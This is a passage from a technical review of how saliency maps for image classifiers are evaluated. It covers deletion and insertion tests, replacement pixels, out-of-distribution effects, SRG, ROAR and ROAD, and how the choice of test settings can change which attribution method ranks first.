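Cai and colleagues object to the whole inference. They take TRACE as evidence that a search can find the sequence of removals that changes the prediction most, even if that sequence doesn't reflect how the model behaves. The search uses only the classifier's outputs for damaged images, so it can't distinguish a patch that carried evidence from one whose removal happens to disrupt the network's output.

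A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose none of an image's 196 patches matters, but replacing any one shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because the altered image looks odd. A search that tries all 196 will typically find a patch that lowers the score by about 0.14, and will rank it first. An attribution method that never ran the classifier on these altered images could pick out that patch only by luck.

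Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could lead the network to exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier's architecture. Partly for this reason, AHA works with grid squares, varies their size and position, and penalises isolated peaks in the map. Wang and Wang also find that small patches make the problem of out-of-distribution images much worse.

Training on many images also gives some protection, since a network can't easily learn an accident that affects only one image. It can still learn a weakness that the classifier has on most images, such as sensitivity to sharp edges around missing pixels. Adjusting the network to a single image, as AHA does in its best results, removes some of this protection. The adjustment also improved Average Drop, from 15.9 to 12.5. Average Drop dims pixels by degrees instead of replacing them in stages, so this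 improvement suggests that at least part of the gain was real.

The replacement image can also cause the problem. Hama and colleagues describe one chosen to differ from the original in only a few pixels but be classified very differently. A deletion test with that image will show that a few pixels decide the prediction, while insertion into a blurred image may show that many do. Hama and colleagues consider both results correct because the two tests measure different things. Likewise, a pixel order is optimal only for a particular replacement.

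Even if a classifier responded sensibly to every damaged image, deletion and insertion could still favour different pixel orders. In the ear-and-eyes example, the best deletion order ranks the ear last and the best insertion order ranks it second, for the same classifier and the same replacement. They disagree because a single ranking can't express that one eye makes the other redundant. Møller and colleagues reply that every method that draws a single heatmap makes the same simplification. This is a fair defence of Ra-NEM against its rivals, but it gives no reason to treat the top-scoring map as the true one.

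The optimum is more useful as a reference point. A tester can compare a map's score on an image with the scores of a random order and the best order TRACE can find, and so judge how much the map's score could improve.

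## Experiments that vary the test settings, above all the replacement pixels

For a linear classifier, the best pixel order changes when the tester adds noise to pixels instead of setting them to zero. This also happens with deep networks, whose response to a damaged image is much harder to predict. Several groups have therefore repeated deletion tests on the same saliency maps with different settings to see whether the same attribution methods still score best.

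### Two reasons for a falling score

A black patch over a dog's face may lower the predicted probability of "dog" because it hides evidence or because few training photographs contain black squares, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

Deleting pixels can also raise a classifier's score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which a handwritten-digit classifier gave 91% confidence to an image of pure noise. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out that some replacement pixels push a network towards particular classes, such as "checkerboard". If the saliency map explains one of those classes, deleting pixels with such a replacement adds evidence for that class.

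Deleting patches in random order gives a rough idea of how well a classifier tolerates the damage. Blücher and colleagues do this and calculate the area under the curve, which is large if the network still recognises the class in the damaged images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also uses random deletion to estimate the effect of out-of-distribution images, and rates tests higher when real attribution methods score very differently from random deletion. But random deletion also removes some evidence for the class, so the area reflects both that loss and the effect of out-of-distribution images.

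### What each replacement leaves behind or adds

No replacement is simply an absence of information:

- Black removes colour and texture but adds edges and dark shapes. It does nothing where the image is already black. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, consider it unsuitable for images with black backgrounds for this reason.
- The mean colour usually contrasts less with its surroundings. If it is the mean of the image itself rather than of the whole dataset, it also leaves a clue, such as the blue of a seascape.
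- Noise destroys local detail but adds a fine texture that real objects rarely have.
- Blur leaves coarse shapes and colours, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues rejected it for deletion.
- Inpainting fills the hole with a guess based on the remaining pixels. The result can look natural, but the guess may restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove.

The name of a replacement can be misleading. Many networks take images from which the dataset's mean colour has been subtracted, so setting a pixel to zero after that step makes it the mean colour rather than black.

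Picard and colleagues tested whether replacement pixels themselves add evidence for a class by giving a ResNet50 images made entirely of them. If a replacement is neutral, the logits for all the classes should be almost equal. But for most of the eight replacements they tried, the network confidently predicted some class.

Blücher and colleagues provide some evidence for using inpainting to replace deleted pixels. They compared five replacements: the mean colour, a colour drawn from the image, pixels from a random training image, a simple inpainting algorithm from the OpenCV library, and a diffusion model, which generates realistic content for the hole. Random deletion lowered the classifier's score least when the diffusion model filled the holes. The effect of deletion was then also close to that of dropping patches from a vision transformer's input, which needs no replacement. Pixels from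 another training image did badly because, although natural, they didn't match the rest of the picture.

A high score after inpainting could also mean that the inpainting model has restored the deleted evidence. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the tester deletes the snow, the inpainting model paints new snow, and if the tester deletes the animal, the model may paint snow there too, which adds evidence. In another of their examples, the tester deletes scattered random pixels for one map and a structured region for the other, but the diffusion model reconstructs much the same scene from both, so the two maps get the same deletion score.

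Qiu and colleagues add that generated content can look realistic to people and still be out of distribution for the classifier. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* inpaints whole patches because its diffusion model isn't used to filling scattered single pixels. This patch-based test separated attribution methods from random deletion by a wider margin than older tests did. For a vision transformer, its results matched those from replacing pixels with blur or the mean colour, which suggests that transformers tolerate crude replacements better than convolutional networks do. In medicine, *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill hidden regions of tissue images.

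Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep the damaged images and discount the classifier's answers to them. They compute an inlier score from the similarity between the network's features for an image and the nearest class. If $m(x)$ is that similarity for the intact image, $m(x')$ for the damaged one and $m(g)$ for a fully occluded one, the inlier score is

$$s = \frac{m(x') - m(g)}{m(x) - m(g)}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. They multiply the class probability by $s$, so a confident prediction on a strange image counts for less.

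This makes sense for a method such as RISE, which averages over many masked images, but it is more doubtful in a deletion test. Removing real evidence also makes an image less similar to its class, so $s$ doesn't measure strangeness alone. Because a low deletion curve counts as good, discounting strange images would also give better scores to maps that produce them.

### The same maps with eleven replacements

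Picard and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, using Xplique's default settings for each method. They measured the logit and tried eleven replacements:

| Group | Replacements |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, dataset mean, dataset median, image mean, random colour |
| Noise | Uniform, normal |
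| Shuffled pixels | From the whole image, from nearby |
| Altered frequencies | Scrambled magnitude, scrambled phase |

The last group changes the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).

The deletion rankings changed substantially from one replacement to another, so a researcher who tested only one could report a winner that would not rank first with another. The insertion rankings were much steadier. On a vision transformer, tested with nine replacements and 6,000 saliency maps, the deletion rankings were as unstable as on the ResNet50, and the insertion rankings were slightly less stable.

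Insertion's steadier rankings may not make it the better test, because its score depends more on images unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by finding its distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. A large distance marks the image as out of distribution. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were strongly out of distribution, while 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from images that were mostly not.

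They conclude that insertion is stable because it largely measures how well a map restores the classifier's prediction from strange images. An attribution method does well if its first few pixels restore something the network can recognise. Whether they do may depend little on which replacement fills the rest of the image.

The two 80% figures partly follow from the shape of good curves. If an insertion curve jumps from 0 to 1 once 10% of the pixels have been restored, four fifths of its area comes from images with at least 18% of their pixels still missing. If a deletion curve falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of pixels, four fifths of its area comes from images missing at most 11%. Some contrast between the tests would therefore appear with any replacement pixels. The concern about insertion still stands, because good and bad maps differ most at the start of the insertion curve,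 when almost the whole image is artificial.

### A replacement made from the classifier

Picard and colleagues set two criteria for a good replacement. It should remove information about the class, measured by how far the logits fall, and keep the altered image close to the training data, measured by the nearest-neighbour distance. None of the existing replacements did well on both. Those that removed the most information also moved the image furthest from the training data, and the rest left more of the object recognisable.

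They also argue that the replacement should not depend on the image, since anything computed from the image carries information about it. This rules out inpainting, blur and the image's own mean colour. They think the replacement should depend on the model, however, because a colour that looks empty to a person may still affect a particular network's output.

Their solution is to search for an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer. They describe the image by its Fourier transform, fix the magnitudes $r$ at the average for the dataset so that the result resembles a natural image, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

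$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. If the search reached exactly zero, the last layer would receive only zeros, and the logits would equal that layer's bias terms. The tester then replaces the deleted pixels with pixels from the resulting image. Picard and colleagues made such images for nine networks, and the images differed visibly depending on architecture, training data and data augmentation.

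The new replacement achieved a better trade-off than the others. This result is encouraging but not fully independent, because the search optimises the two measures almost directly. Features close to zero produce low logits, and Picard and colleagues note that the distance from such features to the nearest training image is limited by the smallest features in the training set. The search also controls only the complete replacement image, while a deletion test mixes its pixels with those of a photograph. A better trade-off makes the altered images more suitable for testing, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

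### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues try to make the choice of replacement matter less by changing the summary of the curves. Their first observation is that the two deletion orders can give opposite answers. With two of their five replacements, three attribution methods ranked as follows, best first:

| Replacement | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient map | LRP, gradient map, Integrated Gradients |
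| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient map, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient map |

Integrated Gradients comes first twice and last twice.

They trace the disagreement to the area $R$ under the curve for a random ordering. If a harsh replacement makes the classifier fail almost immediately, $R$ might be only 0.2. A perfect map can then lower the MoRF area by at most 0.2, so good and bad maps get similar scores. The LeRF area can rise by up to 0.8, so it separates them better. With a gentle replacement and an $R$ of 0.8, the MoRF area has more room to change. The measured differences between maps fit this account, with a correlation with $R$ of 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF.

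Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the improvements over the random ordering in both directions:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - A_{\text{MoRF}}) + (A_{\text{LeRF}} - R) = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

where $A$ is the area under each curve. The random area cancels out, and the best possible score is 1 whatever the value of $R$.

The formula is the area between the perturbation curves from 2015 under a new name. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the similar measure in the older paper's appendix and say that later researchers had not adopted it. Their contribution is an experiment with 40 set-ups, which combine five replacements, four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50. They used these set-ups to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images.

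The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings with MoRF, 23 with LeRF and 7 with SRG. The seven SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. LRP's score also varied far less with SRG, with a variance across the set-ups of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for MoRF and 0.0128 for LeRF.

A method can still benefit if it uses the same replacement as the test. In a test with OpenCV inpainting and 25 patches, Shapley values reached an SRG of 0.47 when their calculation used that inpainting and 0.40 when it used the mean colour. Even with the mean colour, they scored higher than LRP (0.35) and Integrated Gradients (0.23).

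Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw stability because they had not used replacements that remove a lot of information. This may be part of the reason, although pixels from random training images were already enough to confuse the classifiers.

Ranking more methods also gives close scores far more chances to swap. Six methods and a random ordering can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and 12 methods in about 479 million. Picard and colleagues also measure logits, while Blücher and colleagues measure probabilities. Picard and colleagues chart their rankings without counting the reversals or reporting their size, so it is hard to tell whether the leading methods changed places or only methods with nearly equal scores did. SRG removes one known source of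 disagreement, but a tester still needs to try more than one replacement.

Some users of SRG have relied on the original claim. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) adopted SRG because MoRF and LeRF rankings change with the replacement. It compares many variants of perturbation-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, deleting pixels in ten steps and always replacing them with the mean colour. The comparison took close to a billion runs of the classifiers, so repeating it with several replacements would have required a lot more computation.

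### Scattered pixels do more damage

SRG cancels the damage only if deletion harms the image equally in both directions, but the harm also depends on the pattern of the deleted pixels. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that deleting random pixels lowered VGG-16's score faster at first than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this result would mean that a random ranking is a better explanation than Grad-CAM's.

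One experiment compared six attribution methods with a random ordering on ImageNet, using zeros and then noise as the replacement pixels. With both, the random ordering did surprisingly well early on, but its advantage shrank as more pixels were replaced. The three best methods were guided backpropagation, deconvolution and gradient maps. Like the random ordering, they pick isolated pixels, while the other three methods pick adjacent ones.

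Wang and Wang devised a control to separate the effect of the deleted pixels' pattern from that of their location. They took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and deleted $n$ of them at random. This scattered the deletions across the highest-ranked region. On average, a share $n/N$ of the deleted pixels also belonged to Grad-CAM's top $n$. If $n$ equals $N$, the control deletes the same pixels as Grad-CAM.

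The control beat both Grad-CAM and the random ordering. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when it had deleted about half of the region, and vanished as it deleted the rest. The control deleted lower-ranked pixels than Grad-CAM did, so scattering the deletions must lower the score by itself. Location also matters, because scattering deletions within Grad-CAM's region lowered the score more than scattering them over the whole image.

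A deletion test on single pixels is therefore unfair to smooth maps, and it makes the usual random ordering a poor control for them. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order removes a connected region, so a fairer control would delete a random connected region of the same size.

A similar effect may explain a result from the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues. In their pixel-flipping test, which filled deleted pixels by inpainting, the classifier's score fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients but then levelled off. They suggest that deleting the first few pixels creates something like an adversarial example, an image with small changes that exploit a network's weaknesses and disrupt its prediction. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. A test that stopped early would favour Integrated Gradients, although the levelling off suggests that it missed much of the evidence.

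### Adversarial changes instead of deletion

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, turn adversarial examples into the test itself. They don't delete anything. They change every colour value in the image by just 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction hurts the prediction most. If $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, the change is

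$$\delta = \frac{1}{255}\,\text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}\right)$$

The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network usually misclassifies it. The tester then undoes the changes in the map's order, most important pixels first, and plots the probability of the original class. A larger area under the curve indicates a better map. The tester excludes images on which the attack fails.

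Nieradzik and colleagues compared this with deletion and insertion on three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks, giving 15 combinations. They tested 14 attribution methods and added two maps that should do worse than any of them, a random map and one that marked the edges in the image. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similar the rankings were across the 15 combinations.

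| Test | Random map last, out of 15 | Edge map second to last, out of 15 | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, black image | 11 | 4 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, blurred image | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |

Averaged over all 15 combinations, the random map had a better deletion AUC than Grad-CAM, at 0.302 against 0.310. This failure of deletion fits what Wang and Wang found about scattered pixels. The adversarial curves were also much smoother. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, while for deletion it fell or stayed level in only 65%. Nieradzik and colleagues take this as a sign that their images stay in distribution, but the inference is weak, because restoring a pixel that supports another class should lower the probability even on a natural image.

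The bigger problem is that the test favours gradient maps by design. For changes this small, the attack raises the loss by approximately

$$L(X+\delta) - L(X) \approx \frac{1}{255} \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Undoing the change to one pixel therefore recovers an amount proportional to the size of its gradient. To this approximation, the best order is by gradient size, which is how a gradient map ranks pixels. Consistent with this, gradient maps came second, behind SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the image. But gradient maps had the lowest average score of the 14 methods in insertion with a blurred image.

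This also explains some of the consistency across datasets and networks. The adversarial test measures where the network is sensitive to tiny changes, while a deletion test is supposed to measure what happens when the content of a region disappears. A network can be very sensitive to pixels that have little to do with its normal decision. Nieradzik and colleagues' sanity checks are valuable for any test, but a test can pass them without measuring the effect of removing content.

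### Patch size, batch size and the share removed

Deleting patches instead of single pixels gives every map a similar pattern of damage, which reduces the advantage of scattered maps. The best patch size depends on the replacement. Blücher and colleagues found that replacing pixels with the mean colour, image colours or training images did less harm with a few large patches than with many small ones. Both inpainting methods did less harm with small patches, because a small hole is easier to fill convincingly.

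When a patch follows the outline of an object, the network may still recognise the object from its silhouette, as with a grey patch in the exact shape of a bird. Accordingly, simple replacements lowered the score less for these patches than for others, and inpainting did not fit them well into their surroundings.

Blücher and colleagues also estimated how much each choice changed the area under the random curve, which reflects how well the classifier still works after pixels are deleted. The replacement had by far the largest effect, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. But the number of patches was at least as informative as the replacement for predicting which ranking would result.

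Differences between models came largely from training. Of two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture, the one trained on heavily altered images could ignore patches of constant colour, while the standard version quickly lost confidence. People can't tell by looking at a damaged image whether a network will handle it well.

Large batches can hide differences between maps, but very small ones require more computation. Wickstrøm and colleagues also warn that removing one or a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects.

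Stopping early avoids testing on the most heavily damaged images. One option is to stop when the predicted class changes, but as Wickstrøm and colleagues observe, a stopping rule is one more setting for the tester to choose. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports results over a range from 10% to 90% of pixels, and separately at 10% and 20%, so readers can see whether a method's lead depends on the range.

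### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

If the settings can change the ranking, a researcher can try several and publish the one in which a preferred method wins. Wickstrøm and colleagues investigated how far this could go using only settings that are common in the literature. They compared LRP, gradient maps and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered images. On MNIST, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blur was enough to change the winner. The figures are deletion areas, so lower is better:

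| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then made the manipulation systematic by considering 18 combinations of settings for each dataset: three batch sizes, three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and blur), and whether to normalise the map. One form of manipulation picks the combination that gives a single method its best score. The other picks the combination that most improves a favoured method relative to its rivals.

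The second form worked best on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, where each of the three methods could be made to win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient map | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient map | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of these wins are narrow, and the test used only 500 images. On ImageNet, with 100 images, gradient maps ranked first under every choice of settings. However, the settings chosen to favour Kernel SHAP cut its deficit from 3.79 to 0.45, which could make a clear result look like a tie.

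The results for single methods are less dramatic than they look. LRP's area on ImageNet, for example, fell from 129.61 to 41.48, but the areas appear to be sums over the stages of deletion, not averages. If so, doubling the batch size would roughly halve the area without any change in the map. The starting settings for the small images have 28 stages, and some of the published areas exceed 28. A sum of probabilities could exceed 28 only with more stages. Comparisons between methods under the same settings aren't affected, so the reversals are better evidence.

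As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester ranks the methods under every combination of settings in an agreed set $A$ and averages the ranks:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{rank}_m(a)}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of methods and the method with the lowest area has rank 0. A method then has to do well under many settings, so one lucky combination helps it very little. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and gradient maps 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP means little.

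The average can also hide large differences between settings. Gradient maps had the lowest area in every ImageNet comparison that Wickstrøm and colleagues print, both at the starting settings and after each manipulation, yet they have the worst mean rank on ImageNet. Presumably they did badly under the remaining combinations of settings. Those combinations deserve equal weight only if they are good tests, and averaging can't show whether they are. If several replacements in the set suited one method, the average would be biased toward that method.

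Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the set takes expertise, and that a badly chosen one could make manipulation easier. The calculation also requires a lot of computing when there are many methods and settings, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are included. They recommend publishing the ranks for each dataset as well as the average. They also propose an open database of standardised results, so that researchers could compare a new method with existing ones without choosing all the settings themselves.

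## Experiments that train the classifier on images with missing pixels

A classifier trained only on intact photographs may respond unpredictably to images with missing pixels, whatever values replace them. Several groups have therefore trained the classifier on images with missing pixels, so that such images are no longer out of distribution. The tester then has to keep track of which network the saliency maps explain and which one produces the scores, because they are not always the same.

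### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute a saliency map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean of each colour channel.
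3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. For each attribution method and percentage, they trained five new networks and averaged the accuracies, because each training run produces a slightly different network. The experiments took well over a thousand training runs.

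The original network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, not from the loss of information. The remaining tenth of the pixels was nearly enough to recognise the object because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

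The table shows some ImageNet accuracies after retraining. The edge filter is a control that ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes around them, without using the network.

| Pixels removed first | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarGrad, from gradient maps | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradient maps | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| Random ordering | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
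| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient map | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |

Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat the random ordering. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the 15 maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single gradient or Integrated Gradients map.

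Hooker and colleagues write that the three simple methods did worse than the random ordering at every level on every dataset. Their figures show a small exception at the 10% level, where guided backpropagation did better than random on all three datasets. When they squared the simple methods' scores before ranking the pixels, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, all three methods did slightly better than random. So part of the poor result came from ranking pixels with large negative scores last.

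Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. With 10% of the pixels left, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.38% for Integrated Gradients, 63.60% for a random selection and 53.38% for VarGrad. Keeping the top pixels therefore ranks these methods in the opposite order from removing them. Hooker and colleagues preferred removal because it separated the methods more, which is a weak reason for trusting it more.

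### What a new classifier can reveal about the old one

In ROAR, the maps explain the original network, but the scores come from networks retrained on images with missing pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that a finding about the retrained network might not hold for the original. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces alone, and a faithful map marks the face. A new classifier trained on images without the faces can learn to use legs and tails instead. Its accuracy then barely falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

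Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels were uninformative to the original network or other pixels carry the same information. They expect to detect the second case by removing more pixels until none of that information remains and accuracy falls sharply.

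The first half of this reply is reasonable for networks with the same architecture and the same labels. The second half is a large concession, because high accuracy after retraining can mean either a bad map or a good map of redundant evidence, which photographs are full of. Hooker and colleagues also exclude models that ignore some inputs, such as a decision rule that uses a single feature. For those models, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one unless the tester computes new maps after each retraining.

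They tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the label says whether $z$ is positive and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain anything about the label. A linear model was then tested with the true ranking, a random ranking and the true ranking reversed. Without retraining, the reversed ranking lowered accuracy quickly, as if it were a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features had gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

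The formula allows another interpretation, in which the original model relies on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain the noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as strong as the signal. The best linear model uses the uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it, so they are suppressor variables like the ones that Wilming and colleagues studied. Removing them therefore makes the original model perform worse. A retrained model recovers because it can cancel the noise with the four remaining features. The test without retraining thus correctly measured which features the original model used, while ROAR correctly measured which features contain information about the label. For faithfulness, the example supports the objection better than the reply.

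### How the hole can give away the class

Retraining introduces a second problem, which is that the classifier can learn from the location of the deleted pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which the classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A perfect saliency map marks the object, and the tester paints over it in grey. This removes the object, but the grey patch is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained classifier can learn this and be right every time, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

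Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the tester wants to know. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that a viewer couldn't work out from the altered image. In the left-or-right task with grey filling, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, and the altered image still reveals the class completely. If the filling were invisible, they would be 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the altered image would reveal nothing about the class.

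In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white images. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to find the replaced pixels in an altered image, and it made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a single fixed colour.

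Leakage may also explain why Integrated Gradients did badly when Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels it ranked highest and well when they kept them. If these scattered pixels trace the object's outline, the outline stays visible in both tests. Accuracy then stays high, which counts against the map when the pixels are removed and in its favour when they are kept.

### ROAD: harder-to-see replacements

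Rong and colleagues' answer is to hide the mask. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so a program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their exact fit to the formula. Rong and colleagues call this method noisy linear imputation.

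They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on guided backpropagation, and measured how closely the rankings from different versions of the test agreed. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
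| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Of the four variants of Integrated Gradients, the one smoothed by SmoothGrad ranked worst under MoRF and best under LeRF when deleted pixels were replaced with a fixed colour and the classifier was retrained. With the new filling, it ranked best under both. Ordinary SmoothGrad was among the methods that failed in ROAR, so that failure may have been due more to the mask than to the saliency maps.

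Retraining now changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues dropped it. The final version of ROAD scores the original network, the one that the maps explain, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. The speedup comes entirely from skipping the retraining, since filling the missing pixels with a fixed colour took only 18 seconds without retraining.

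The filled pixels are easier to detect than these results suggest. Rong and colleagues tested detection on images with pixels removed at random, where most gaps have intact neighbours. Deleting pixels by saliency may remove a whole head, and averaging inwards from the edges of the hole produces a smooth patch that a network could easily learn to spot. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF is also only indirect evidence that either is right. Rong and colleagues note that the two orders may measure different strengths, so perfect agreement might not be desirable.

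### Blurry maps score better

A blurred saliency map can't contain more information about the network than the original map, because the blurring uses nothing but the map. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, build a test of ROAR on this principle, the data processing inequality. If $A$ is a map of the image $X$, $\tilde{A}$ the same map after processing, and $Z$ the network and attribution method behind it, then

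$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

They prove that ROAR can nevertheless give the processed map a better score. In their example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. The attribution method ranks the first pixel higher for one network and the second higher for another, and the tester sets the higher-ranked pixel to zero. The best retrained classifier is then right 75% of the time. If every map is processed so that the first pixel always ranks higher, the maps no longer contain any information about which network they explain. But the tester now always zeroes the pixel that gives the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the ROAR score improves.

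Song and colleagues then applied two simple filters to real maps, a slight Gaussian blur and one that replaced each value with the largest in a 3 by 3 square. They compared nine kinds of map on CIFAR-10, house numbers and bird photographs at three levels of removal, which makes 81 comparisons. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the other filter in 74. The ROAD score improved in 78 and 76, respectively. These counts include improvements of any size, and some were small. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, presumably because its maps are already coarse.

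Across the unprocessed maps, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy in a linear fit, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask.

This does not prove that the better scores are wrong. Blurring a noisy map loses information but can still improve the order of its pixels, just as averaging several bad measurements can give a better estimate. Conversely, a map whose pixels have been scrambled by a known rule contains as much information as the original, but is useless for ranking until it is unscrambled. So processing a map may make its ranking more faithful even though, by the inequality, it cannot add information about the network.

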